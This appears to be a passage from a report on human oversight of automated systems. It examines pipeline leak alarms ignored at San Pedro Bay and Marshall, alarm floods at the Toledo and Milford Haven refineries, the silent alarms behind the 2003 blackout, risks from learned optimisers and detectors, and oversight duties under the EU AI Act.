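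The manual test provided the clearest evidence of a leak. For two hours, staff at each end read the flow meters every 30 minutes and found 16 to 20 barrels an hour missing. Beta's procedure treated a 5 per cent difference over an hour as a sign of a leak, so even the lower figure was over the limit if the line was carrying less than 320 barrels an hour. The excess water might have distorted the meter readings too, so the result was not proof. But the test required the pump to keep running, and it took place during the longest stretch of pumping that night, about three hours.

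The operators then stopped the pump and sent out the patrol boat. Its crew searched from 03:30 to 05:10 with a spotlight and flashlights, and tried to smell oil on the water. They reported finding nothing, and a minute later the night operator restarted the pump. A failed search in the dark is weak evidence that there was no leak. If the odds were 2 to 1 in favor of a leak beforehand, and such a search would find a slick half the time, finding nothing would only reduce the odds to even.

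Other people had better evidence of a leak, but it never reached the control room. At 18:13 the crew of another vessel saw a sheen on the water and reported it to the Coast Guard and then to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills. A satellite image taken at 18:58 also showed a possible slick, and the centre heard about it at 01:57. The centre had no duty to tell Beta and did not. The responding agencies decided that nobody could go out to look before morning.

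### Two hours' sleep and an order in red

The day operator had slept for about two hours before starting work that morning. Wildfires had delayed the night operator, so the day operator had covered an 18-hour shift. PHMSA, the US pipeline regulator, put the shift at 22.5 hours. NTSB concluded that fatigue probably affected the day operator but that poor training explained the wrong response. Part of its reasoning was that the night operator was there for the first two alarms and agreed with the response. That seems reasonable, although the night operator had been up since about 14:00 and was still on duty at the last restart, at 05:11.

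The night operator had worked in offshore production for over 43 years and the day operator had been on this pipeline for 13, but neither had formal training on the leak detector or practice on a simulator. Beta had no records of rehearsing an emergency shutdown in the previous five years. Amplify Energy, Beta's parent company, said a course on leak detection software was meant for the people who maintained the software and was not relevant to those who used it.

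Beta's written procedure, in bold red letters, required operators to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the detector indicated one, and then to close valves at three locations. The operators stopped the pump eight times but did not isolate the line.

Following the procedure at 16:10 would have made the spill much smaller, though it is hard to say by how much. PHMSA estimated that about 34 barrels had escaped by 16:15, or 6 per cent of the final total. If all of that leaked in the five minutes after the alarm, the rate was about 400 barrels an hour, at least 20 times the rate measured in the manual test. Some oil would still have leaked after the pump stopped.

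### Marshall: a plausible diagnosis

Line 6B, a 30-inch pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge, ruptured at Marshall at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), operators in Edmonton received low-pressure alarms at once and a severe leak alarm within five minutes. An analyst who interpreted the leak-detection software for them wrongly attributed the leak alarm to column separation, which happens when the pressure falls so low that some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a bubble in the pipe. The alarm then cleared, as these alarms do whenever the flow stops, and the operators were no longer concerned.

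The next shift restarted the line at 04:04, and the leak alarm returned within eight minutes. Enbridge required operators to shut down if they could not clear column separation in 10 minutes, but a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill the pipe. The pumps ran for about an hour, during which the operator told a colleague at the terminal at the far end that either the line had drained or "I'm leaking". Oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only about 71,000 gallons since the restart.

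At 06:35 the shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor. A second analyst called the alarm "false", saying the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor told them to try again, and they pumped for another half-hour. Afterwards the operator said "it looks like a leak".

On the third shift, an operator checked the records and noticed the sudden pressure drop at Marshall. A shift lead asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager didn't think so, because "We haven't had any phone calls", and was willing to let them restart the line. Residents had been phoning the emergency services about the smell since 21:25 the previous evening. At 11:17 a gas company worker rang Enbridge to report oil in a creek, and the operators began closing valves a minute later. The line had lost about 843,000 gallons, 81 per cent of it pumped into the line during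 the two restarts, and the clean-up cost more than $767 million.

Diagnosing column separation (a gap in the oil) did not rule out a leak, because a rupture also empties part of the pipe and produces the same signs. The staff treated the gap as the explanation for those signs, when they needed to find out what had caused it.

It was also unclear who should decide whether to restart. Analysts were instructed to report that the software was unreliable and leave that decision to the operator, but the control room expected the analyst to declare the alarm valid or false. Operators had full authority to stop the flow, but the NTSB found that the analyst had in effect become the team's leader. An AI assistant that explains alarms would be in a similar position. If it gave operators a plausible cause, they might well stop looking for others, even if it had been instructed to leave the decision to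 them.

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its operators blamed column separation and faulty instruments for alarms on another line and kept pumping for more than an hour after it ruptured. The rupture spilled 1.7 million gallons, and the company adopted the 10-minute limit as a result.

### Main Pass: the data without an alarm

On the evening of 15 November 2023, an underwater pipeline at Main Pass, off Louisiana, began to leak after the seabed moved and shifted it and a fitting lost its seal. About 1.1 million gallons of crude oil escaped. According to NTSB's *Third Coast Infrastructure LLC Crude Oil Release*, the control system's data showed signs of a leak for more than 11 hours, but no alarm alerted the operator to them. The operator was unsure whether the data were accurate and did not shut the line down. In its final report, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), NTSB also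 found that the pipeline's owner had missed several chances to assess the danger from seabed movement, which was well known in the industry.

In January 2026 PHMSA announced the largest civil penalty it has ever proposed in a pipeline safety case (S&P Global, 2026). The alleged violations include failures in leak detection and emergency response.

### Plenty of checking, little discrimination

All of these operators used their own judgment. Those at San Pedro Bay spent the night investigating, and they would have scored very well on a measure of oversight that counted checks and interventions.

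The two-rate test gives a different result. All eight alarms were correct, and the operators restarted the pump after seven of them, a rejection rate of 88 per cent. All eight came from one leak, so the seven restarts are closer to a single mistake than to seven separate ones. The share of false alarms the operators rejected is unknown. The company may have had the figures, since the night operator had seen false leak alarms on the line before and Beta's procedures required a monthly review of false alarms. But even if the operators had rejected every false alarm, the gap between the two rejection rates would be only about 12 points. They were closer to the distrustful operator in the first section's table than to the rubber-stamper.

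At Marshall, the staff dismissed a correct alarm after accepting a wrong explanation for it. Analysts there received an average of 1.6 to 4.2 calls about leak alarms per 12-hour shift in 2010, or roughly 1,200 to 3,100 a year. If only one of those calls concerned a real leak, an analyst who always answered "not a leak" would have been right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. The operator on the second shift suspected a leak but kept pumping. This resembles what Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias, except that the operator deferred to colleagues who interpreted the software rather than to the software itself.

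At Main Pass, the control system's silence was the wrong output. The operator evidently saw readings that contradicted it and doubted the readings.

### How much of this is hindsight?

We know there was a leak, so the evidence for it is easy to pick out. The operators also had to consider water in the line, a bad data link and a history of false alarms. They may have correctly dismissed many similar alarms on other nights, which nobody investigated.

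The operators' first reaction at San Pedro Bay was defensible, because the alarm came about ten minutes after a serious upset and water was a reasonable explanation. The later restarts are much harder to defend, because the alarm came back within 10 to 17 minutes every time. If water was causing all the alarms, the repeats would have added little evidence of a leak, as the earlier section on repeated alarms explained. But by 02:20 the operators also had a manual test that pointed to a leak and did not depend on the software.

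They could also have made a better check early on by having the patrol boat search in daylight. The first alarm came at 16:10, and sunset was at 18:37. That night, the boat's crew started searching about an hour after Beta called, so if Beta had called at 16:10, they could have been searching by about 17:10, with well over an hour of daylight left. The next morning, the boat found the slick within an hour of starting its search. The slick might have been smaller the evening before, but the crew of the other vessel could see it at 18:13.

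The NTSB says it was "natural" for the staff to blame column separation for the Marshall alarms, since ruptures were rare and leak alarms were common when lines started or stopped. Richard Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert, estimated in Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* that 99 in 100 leak alarms are false. But leak alarms were much rarer on Line 6B than across Enbridge's network as a whole. In the previous year, staff had attributed only three leak alarms on the line to column separation, none of them near Marshall. Column separation is also most common on high ground, and the land around Marshall is nearly flat. The staff could have looked up both the alarm history and the terrain that night.

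Even if the chance of a leak had been only 1 in 100, it would have been worth sending someone to look before restarting. Enbridge's 1991 spill reportedly cost $7.5 million to clean up, so a 1 per cent chance of another had an expected cost of about $75,000. The Marshall accident shut the line until September and cost the company $13.2 million in lost revenue, or roughly $200,000 to $350,000 a day. The company could therefore have justified waiting five to nine hours. After the gas worker phoned, an employee from the local maintenance shop took 24 minutes to confirm that there was oil. This calculation uses the spill cost Enbridge knew before the accident, not the $767 million it learned of afterwards.

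The companies also wrote their shutdown rules before the accidents, so the rules don't depend on hindsight. Beta's procedure required a shutdown whenever the detector indicated a leak, and Enbridge's required one after 10 minutes. Such rules exist because operators in a puzzling situation are likely to find a reason to keep pumping. Still, it would be unfair to blame only the operators for breaking a rule that their company had no record of rehearsing. The NTSB instead named the position of the anchorages as the probable cause of the San Pedro Bay accident, and listed Beta's poor training as a reason the spill was so large.

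### Should a leak alarm stop the pumps?

A company could guard against operators explaining away a correct leak alarm by having the alarm stop the pumps automatically. The oil would then stop flowing even if the operators did nothing. The San Pedro Bay pipeline already had an automatic stop for very low pressure, so extending it to leak alarms would not have required a new kind of control.

The times in NTSB's accounts allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The table's figures assume the operators would still have restarted the pumps as often as they did, and count only time when the pumps were running.

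| Accident | Pumping after the first leak alarm | If every leak alarm had stopped the pumps | If the first alarm had also blocked restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Pedro Bay | About 425 minutes | 94 minutes | None |
| Marshall | About 91 minutes | 24 minutes | None |
| Main Pass | No leak alarm | No effect | No effect |

An automatic stop would have prevented about three-quarters of the pumping in the first two accidents, and blocking restarts would have prevented the rest. Blocking restarts matters at San Pedro Bay, where the operators readily stopped the pump but kept restarting it. At Marshall the line was already shut down when the first leak alarm came, and the company only had to leave it off until someone had checked it.

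False alarms are the main argument against an automatic stop. Enbridge's analysts took about three to eight calls a day across the network, and shutting down a pipeline for each one would have been very disruptive. An automatic stop is easier to justify for San Pedro Bay because the damage was so large. If only 1 leak alarm in 1,000 was real, and a prompt stop would have avoided $150 million of the $160 million in damage, stopping for every alarm would have been worthwhile as long as each stop cost less than $150,000.

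Stopping also puts some strain on the pipe. The Marshall pipeline ruptured during a shutdown, less than a minute after an operator raised the pressure upstream of a valve. The pressure was within its limit, but the pipe was already cracked. At San Pedro Bay, pressure changes during normal operation made the crack grow. A system that stopped and restarted a damaged line every week to limit leaks could make the line leak sooner.

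Stopping a pipeline can also hide signs of a leak. Readings at the two ends of a line diverge for several minutes after a pump starts or stops, and Enbridge's leak alarms cleared when the flow stopped. An automatic system that allowed a restart as soon as the alarm cleared would therefore have been little use at Marshall. The system has to block a restart until someone has checked the line in a way that does not depend on the detector.

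Companies might also respond to unwanted shutdowns by making the detector less sensitive or switching it off. PHMSA alleged that a superintendent at San Pedro Bay told the operator to put the leak detector into "sleep" mode, which disables detection and suppresses its alarms. Amplify has contested the regulator's findings. If an alarm alone led staff to disable the detector, automatic shutdowns would give them a stronger reason to do so.

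An automatic stop seems justified on lines like these two, where leak alarms are rare or a spill would be very expensive, provided it also blocks restarts. On a line with false alarms every day, the company would need to improve the detector first. The same reasoning applies to a learned detector, but the company would have to measure its false alarms on each line before letting it stop the pumps there.

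### What the companies changed

After the Marshall spill, Enbridge extended its work on safety culture, which had focused on injuries at work sites, to the control centre. The NTSB found that the company had trained operators individually and never as a team with the analysts and supervisors. It recommended joint exercises twice a year, covering the control-system readings and the leak-detection software. These would let an operator who suspected a leak practise disagreeing with an analyst.

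Beta replaced the leak detector at San Pedro Bay with one designed for the type of oil in the line, mainly to locate leaks more accurately. The detector's supplier trained the crews before the pipeline restarted in April 2023, and crews must now repeat the training every year. The company also spent about $180,000 on the communication network, which reduced communication-loss alarms, and planned to add a third control-room operator to each crew for a three-year trial. These changes address two of the operators' three explanations and the staffing gap that led to the long shift. The changes NTSB describes do not include stopping the pipeline automatically when a leak alarm sounds.

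Under its plea agreements in federal and state court, Beta must also report every leak alarm immediately to California's State Warning Center, which is staffed around the clock. If this rule had applied in 2021, the centre would have known about a leak alarm at 16:10, and someone could have connected it with the sheen that the vessel's crew reported two hours later.

Third Coast, which owns the Main Pass pipeline, reported that it was installing leak-detection software and had added a leak alarm to its control system. It also added leak detection to its procedures and training. The alarm sounds when the flow departs too far from historical patterns, so harmless changes can also set it off. Operators at Main Pass will no longer have to spot a leak from the raw data, but like the operators at San Pedro Bay, they will have to decide whether an alarm is real.

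## Refinery and power-grid accidents with too many alarms or none

The operators at San Pedro Bay had all night to interpret one leak alarm. At BP's refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022, one console received 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours, about one every 12 seconds, before a fire killed two workers. In the North American blackout of August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio power company had stopped working, and its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. The official reports describe conventional alarms and instruments, not machine learning, but operators of machine-learning systems could face both problems.

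### Toledo: how naphtha reached the furnaces

The fullest account is *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). Naphtha is a flammable liquid that refineries distil from crude oil. At Toledo it collected in a drum at the top of the crude oil tower. Some went to a hydrotreater for further processing, and some to a gas plant, where a second tower used it to wash sulphur compounds out of gas. The cleaned gas flowed to a mix drum that supplied the refinery's furnaces and boilers. The mix drum was supposed to hold gas and a little liquid, which field workers drained by hand.

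The trouble began the evening before with a level meter that engineers had installed during a maintenance shutdown that summer. They had calibrated it differently from the old one, so water spilled into the naphtha at a reading of 69 per cent instead of 100, but nobody had told the operators. The reading levelled off at 69 per cent shortly before midnight, and water flowed on into the gas plant. By morning, rising pressure had opened two relief valves near the hydrotreater. One of them shook so violently that a drain line broke off at 08:12, and the operators had to shut the hydrotreater down.

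They also put the gas plant into bypass, but this left an open path from its tower to the mix drum. BP kept the crude tower running, although its naphtha could now go only to storage. The tower's pressure exceeded the setting of its relief valves 11 times that day. In the afternoon, managers and engineers considered shutting the tower down or recirculating oil without fresh feed, but decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it.

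The night shift took over at about 16:30. At 16:56 an operator began cutting off the light crude to reduce the amount of naphtha. The sudden change upset the tower instead, and the drum at the top went from 65 to 89 per cent full in less than two minutes. The line to storage was already at capacity, so at 17:41 the operators opened the valve to the idle gas plant to store the naphtha there. They didn't know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the plant's tower. Naphtha filled the tower, spilled through the bypass into the mix drum at 18:09 and reached the furnaces by 18:20.

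Field workers drained the mix drum to the flare system and a sewer. Two of them, brothers, then opened more valves and released naphtha onto the ground. They may have thought it was the usual mixture of water and amine, which does not burn. The vapour ignited at 18:46, probably at a furnace, and both brothers died.

### Which alarms the operators answered

| Time | Signal | What the operators did |
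|---|---|---|
| 17:39 | High level in the crude tower's drum | Opened the valve to the gas plant at 17:41 |
| 17:53 | Two high-level alarms on the gas plant's tower | Shelved both at 18:06, which hid them from the list of active alarms |
| 18:10 | High level in the mix drum | Radioed field workers at 18:16 |
| 18:15 | Very high level in the mix drum | Acknowledged the alarm at 18:21 and told field workers to drain faster |
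| Repeatedly before the fire | High flow from the gas plant to the mix drum | Nothing, as far as CSB could find |
| 18:30 | Flammable gas near the mix drum | Nothing, because the alarm did not sound in the control room |

The operators took six minutes to act on the first mix-drum alarm, while 55 alarms arrived in seven minutes. They then had the drum drained, but they needed to close the valve they had opened at 17:41. Naphtha was entering the gas plant at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the most its flow meter could show. BP estimated that the drain to the flare could remove about 9,800 barrels a day. The operators closed the valve at 19:04, 18 minutes after the vapour ignited.

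Naphtha had overflowed into the mix drum by the same route during an earlier upset in November 2019, after operators sent it to the gas plant. That time they closed the valve before any reached the furnaces. BP's investigation recommended ways to prevent an ice-like blockage in the gas plant, but nothing to prevent the overflow. In 2016 engineers had dropped a planned safeguard that would have closed the valve automatically when the tower was too full. They judged that a relief valve was enough, although it protected the tower against excess pressure and could not stop an overflow.

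BP therefore relied on operators to respond to alarms in much worse conditions than HSE assumes when it allows for one failure in ten. One of the two operators that night had worked the console alone for less than a month. The refinery had no simulator for the crude tower. Its procedures gave operators full authority to shut a unit down, but one operator told investigators he had seen the situation as a "normal upset".

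The CSB concludes that the alarm flood overwhelmed the operators, and that they might have found the source of the naphtha if they had been less overloaded. This is plausible, but the two shelved alarms suggest that the flood was only part of the problem. The operators had filled the tower on purpose, so they expected its high-level alarms and might have shelved them even without the flood. They didn't realise where the naphtha would go next.

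The flood would also have been hard to eliminate. Between 17:30 and 18:45, the console received 765 alarms from 203 sources, or about 102 every ten minutes. CSB argues that BP could have made the flood more manageable by stopping alarms from repeating while a reading hovered near its limit. Six alarms accounted for 47 per cent of the total, and without them the rate would have been about 54 every ten minutes. If each of the 203 sources had sounded only once, the rate would still have been 27, nearly three times the common threshold for a flood.

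The most repetitive alarm, for high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, sounded 22 times in one minute at 18:30. It was also one of the most useful, because it pointed to the source of the naphtha. An operator who had learned to ignore repeating alarms would have ignored it too.

### Wrong readings in the middle of the flood

The mix drum had two level meters, and they disagreed. A radar meter measured the height of the liquid and showed that it had reached the top of the measured range. The other meter worked from the weight of the liquid, and engineers had calibrated it for water and amine. Naphtha is about two-thirds as dense, so when the liquid reached the top of the range, this meter read

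0.67 / 0.998 = 67 per cent

Its "very high" alarm therefore never sounded. At 18:32 the brothers opened a valve on that meter to release more liquid, and its reading fell to zero. Three minutes later an operator radioed that the level "might have broke", although the drum was still full.

If both meters were working, their different readings meant that the liquid was lighter than water, and so probably a hydrocarbon. The meters had disagreed in the same way in 2019, when one read 100 per cent and the other about 65.

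The reading from the gas detector near the drum passed its alarm limit 16 minutes before the fire. The detector's horn sounded outdoors, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room. The console still displayed the reading, but an operator would have had to look for it during a flood of other alarms.

### What the next owner changed

Ohio Refining Company took over the refinery in February 2023. It restricted the valve to the gas plant, which can now pass at most about 10,000 barrels a day instead of an estimated 30,000. This is close to what BP thought the old drain to the flare could carry, so a repeat of the overflow should be much easier to contain. The mix drum now drains to the flare automatically. These are probably the most valuable changes, because they work even if operators misread the situation.

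The company also added an alarm that sounds when the two level meters differ by more than 10 per cent, a sign that the liquid is probably a hydrocarbon. Another new procedure specifies when to shut down the crude tower or recirculate its oil. The CSB calculates that this rule would have applied before noon on the day of the fire. Operators could have followed it without first diagnosing the upset or sorting through the alarms.

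The company's first new alarm policy, in June 2023, still measured alarm floods as a share of each month. CSB pointed out that a console could be flooded with alarms for seven hours of a single shift and still meet the industry's monthly target. The company now measures floods daily as well, and its engineers review every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* reports that a review of the alarms has "significantly improved" performance at the crude tower's console, but gives no figures. Even good figures from normal days would reveal little about how the console would perform in the next major upset. In January and February 2022, it averaged about five alarms an hour, well within BP's own target.

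According to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2024), by December 2024 the company had dealt with overflow in the vessels most closely involved in the accident, but not yet in the rest of the refinery. In May 2025 the board closed its recommendation on managing abnormal situations (Messer, *Board Action Report*, 2025). It also closed its recommendation on workers' authority to stop unsafe work, according to a second memo by Messer.

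A more recent accident, a June 2025 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, also began with a valve and caused $95 million in damage. The CSB found that inadvertently opened valves had let flammable gas flow back into a furnace, according to *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026). An alarm can only respond after such a mistake has had some effect, so a device that prevents the wrong valve from opening gives better protection where engineers can build one.

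### Milford Haven: a similar flood in 1994

The Toledo accident closely resembles one 28 years earlier at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how a lightning storm upset several units on the morning of 24 July 1994. Operators kept one of them, a catalytic cracker, running. According to *Explosion et incendies*, a summary by the Belgian government's chemical-risk inspectors (Direction risques chimiques), some valves there had closed after a low-level alarm, and one failed to reopen although the control room showed it as open.

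Pumps kept sending liquid into a vessel that had no working outlet. The liquid escaped through the relief system into the flare line, which was not built for it, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm began to disrupt the plant. HSE's full investigation, published in 1997, found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, a rate of 250 every ten minutes, compared with a peak of 281 at Toledo.

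HSE also criticised displays that gave no overview of the process, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. All these problems recurred in some form at Toledo. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes in its *Milford Haven incident summary* that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor.

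By 2022 the industry had written that lesson into its guidance. A British guide to alarm systems appeared in 1999 and an American standard in 2009. BP had belonged to an industry group on abnormal situations since 1994, and its own guidance warned that the worst alarm floods usually follow a major upset. BP knew about the danger but had not prepared this console for it. Two accidents can't show whether the standards have made alarm floods rarer. The low alarm rates at Toledo in early 2022 suggest that a company can meet its targets on ordinary days and still leave its operators unprotected during a major upset.

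### Texas City: a full tower with a falling level

The 2022 Toledo fire was the largest fatal accident at a BP-run refinery in the United States since Texas City in 2005, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024). The Texas City explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. It happened as operators restarted a unit after maintenance. They filled a distillation tower with its outlet valve closed until liquid overflowed into a second vessel and then into the open air, where the vapour ignited.

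The board's 2007 report on Texas City found that the tower's level meter showed less than 10 feet of liquid, and falling, when the tower held about 158 feet. The meter covered only the bottom of the tower and measured the upward push of the liquid on a submerged weight. Once the liquid covered the weight completely, adding more did not change the reading. Heating the liquid made it less dense, so the reading fell while the tower filled. As at Toledo, the meter had been calibrated for a liquid of a different density.

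One high-level alarm stayed on throughout the start-up. According to the CSB's comparison of the two accidents, nobody responded appropriately to this alarm, and operators commonly followed an informal practice of filling the tower beyond the meter's range. An alarm that sounds at every start-up gives no warning when a particular start-up goes wrong. The alarm on the second vessel never sounded.

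The operators could have detected the overfilling without a level meter by comparing flow in with flow out, as pipeline operators do to find leaks. After Texas City, the CSB recommended displays that show this comparison. Seventeen years after that accident, the Toledo operators had no such display for the gas plant's tower.

### The 2003 blackout: no alarms for nearly two hours

According to the 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003. The operators' screens still displayed readings, but no new alarms appeared.

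A high-voltage line that FirstEnergy shared with a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, switched off and on again at 14:27. American Electric Power phoned about it five minutes later, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of it. When American Electric Power called again at 15:19 to confirm it, an operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed after touching trees. Restarting a failed server didn't bring the alarms back, and the technical staff who restarted it didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working.

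The failures spread out of control at 16:06, and about 50 million people lost power. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron beforehand could have prevented this. But because the alarms had failed, the operators didn't know they had lost three lines and had no reason to cut anyone off. Trees that had grown too close to the lines and faulty monitoring at the regional coordinator also contributed to the blackout.

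Under the two-rate test, the operators accepted a wrong output when they trusted the absence of an alarm despite a phone call that contradicted it. The operator at Main Pass, who had no leak alarm, similarly doubted the flow data. A flood of alarms at least makes it obvious that something is wrong, so operators can shut the plant down without knowing what it is. When no alarm sounds, they first have to suspect the alarm system.

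A long silence can itself be evidence. If alarms arrive independently at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance of hearing none for T hours is

P(silence) = e^(−λT)

The Toledo console averaged 5.65 alarms an hour in February 2022. At that rate, a working alarm system would be silent for an hour about once in 284 hours, and for two hours about once in 81,000. Suppose the alarm software fails unnoticed once every ten years, or about once in 87,600 hours. After one silent hour, the odds that it has failed are about 1 to 308. After two, they are about even. FirstEnergy's operators had 112 minutes between the last alarm and when the grid failures spread out of control.

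Real alarms come in clusters, so long quiet spells are more common than this formula implies, and operators would take even longer to become suspicious. A test message sent to the console every minute would work far better, because operators could notice within a minute or two that it was missing.

### What carries over to machine learning

None of these reports documents a learned system that failed in the same way. The points below are inferences from conventional equipment.

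An optimiser could hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge warned of automatic control in general. Simple controllers did this at Toledo. When water got into the gas plant, they opened valves further as levels rose, and passed the extra flow downstream until a relief valve opened. One valve that normally stood 30 to 40 per cent open reached 56 per cent. Later, when an operator cut off the light crude, a pump automatically replaced it with heavy crude, so the total flow stayed the same although about a third of the feed had changed. A learned optimiser that adjusted dozens of settings at once might keep the measured values on target for longer. Operators would then have to look for the fault in the settings, and would have less time to deal with it once the optimiser reached its limits.

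An anomaly detector could add to an alarm flood. On the day of the fire, a detector trained on normal operation would probably have been in alarm for most of 12 hours, correctly, but the operators already knew that the plant was behaving abnormally. If it had also flagged each of the 203 alarm sources once between 17:30 and 18:45, it would have raised the alarm rate from about 102 to 129 every ten minutes. A learned ranking might have helped by moving the gas plant's flow alarm to the top of the list. But if it had learned that rapidly repeating alarms are usually a nuisance, it would have moved that alarm down. The refinery's records contained only one similar overflow from which it could have learned that such alarms can matter.

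A detector could fail without raising an alarm. If the data feeding it froze at normal values, its error score would stay low whatever happened in the plant. It might also lose a single important input without anyone noticing. At Toledo, the mix drum's radar meter stopped sending readings to the refinery's historical database in August 2021, 13 months before the fire, although operators could still see them on their screens. A model that took its data from that database would have had only the other meter, the one that read 67 per cent. An operator who checked the model against the console would have seen the radar meter's correct reading and might well have assumed that the model was using it too.

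## What rules require of operators and what surveys, interviews and logs show

BP's procedures at Toledo gave operators full authority to shut a unit down, but this was little help to an operator who thought the upset was normal. Most rules on human oversight similarly require a responsible person to have the training, information and authority to intervene. None of the rules below requires a company to measure how often that person rejects wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones. Surveys and interviews rarely measure these rates either. Control-system logs could be used to measure them, but only after someone has judged which outputs were wrong.

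### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets out oversight duties in unusual detail. Its Article 14, as Gaube and colleagues explain, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems in order to limit the risks that technical safeguards leave. The first duty falls on the provider, the firm that puts the system on the market. It has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, in proportion to the risk:

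- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

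This law is one of the few that mention automation bias by name, but it requires only that operators be able to stay aware of it. Even experts become complacent, so an operator who knows about the bias may well still show it. A provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual and a warning on the screen are enough to comply.

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants, Bye (2026) asks when a company has fulfilled the Act's requirement, and whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". Much as Bainbridge did in 1983, Bye doubts that people who have only monitored a plant for years will still be able to intervene.

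Technical standards were supposed to settle some of these questions. A system that meets them is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Companies therefore have no official benchmark yet for how much oversight is enough.

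### Which plants the Act reaches

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a "safety component" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55*, DATUREX's copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, explains that these systems are classed as high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale.

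The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the category. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once. But the definition of a safety component is wider than the term suggests. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if it has some other purpose but its failure would endanger health, safety or property. An optimiser bought only to save energy could qualify in the second way.

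The table applies the category to the kinds of system that plants use. Regulators and courts may read it differently.

| System | In the critical-infrastructure category? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Learned leak detector on a gas supply line | Probably | Its purpose is safety |
| Learned optimiser for pressures in a gas network | Possibly | A failure might endanger people |
| Tool that suggests actions to power-grid operators | Possibly | It depends on what a bad suggestion could cause |
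| Anomaly detector used only against cyberattacks | No | The Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity |
| Leak detector on a crude oil pipeline | No | Oil is not on the list |
| Optimiser in a refinery or chemical plant | No | Neither is on the list |

The last two rows cover most of the plants in the earlier sections. For example, Evonik Oxeno's advisory system in Marl and Antwerp runs in the EU, but in chemical plants. Such a system could still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as some pressure equipment.

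None of these duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. McCann FitzGerald notes that the substance of the duties has otherwise stayed the same. Most systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that installs a learned controller in 2027 may avoid Article 14 for years.

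### From a survey of control rooms to a pipeline rule

The US rule on pipeline control rooms does not mention machine learning. It followed a series of accidents with conventional control systems. NTSB's *Supervisory Control and Data Acquisition (SCADA) in Liquid Pipelines* (2005) examined 13 of these accidents, from 1992 to 2004, and found that some aspect of the control system had made ten worse. The main problem was the delay between the operator recognising a leak and starting to limit it. NTSB also visited 12 companies, interviewed 69 people and surveyed control centres, 87 per cent of which replied.

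NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2005) reports weaknesses in alarm management and operator training. Of 78 control centres, 26 had no plan for reviewing their alarms. More than a quarter of companies did not rank alarms by priority, and only 23 of 91 centres had a simulator for training. Operators learned mostly on the job, where they might never see a leak. At one site, the alarm codes were more useful to the person managing the software than to the operator. At another company, when nobody was at the console, alarms went to a receptionist or an answering service, who then called the operator on duty.

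One of the accidents shows that an operator can misread an alarm because others sound within seconds of it. Near Gramercy, Louisiana, in 1996, an alarm indicated that more liquid was entering a pipeline than leaving it. The operator misread it when it sounded 11 seconds after one alarm and 4 seconds before another, but understood it and acted when it sounded on its own an hour later. The company later cut its leak alarms from between 150 and 200 a day to 60, which is still one every 24 minutes.

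The survey also found that more than half of the companies with leak-detection software said it had found a leak at some time. A company can truthfully say this after one success and any number of misses, so the question can make the software look more effective than it is. Among 16 pipelines that had such software and leaked more than 50,000 gallons, the software was the first to detect the leak in only 6 cases (38 per cent).

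Ten of the 18 operators whom NTSB interviewed disliked working nights or were not getting enough sleep, and 11 of the 12 companies used rotating 12-hour shifts. The regulator at the time had searched its accident database and concluded that fatigue was not a factor in pipeline accidents, but the database contained no information about operators' work schedules.

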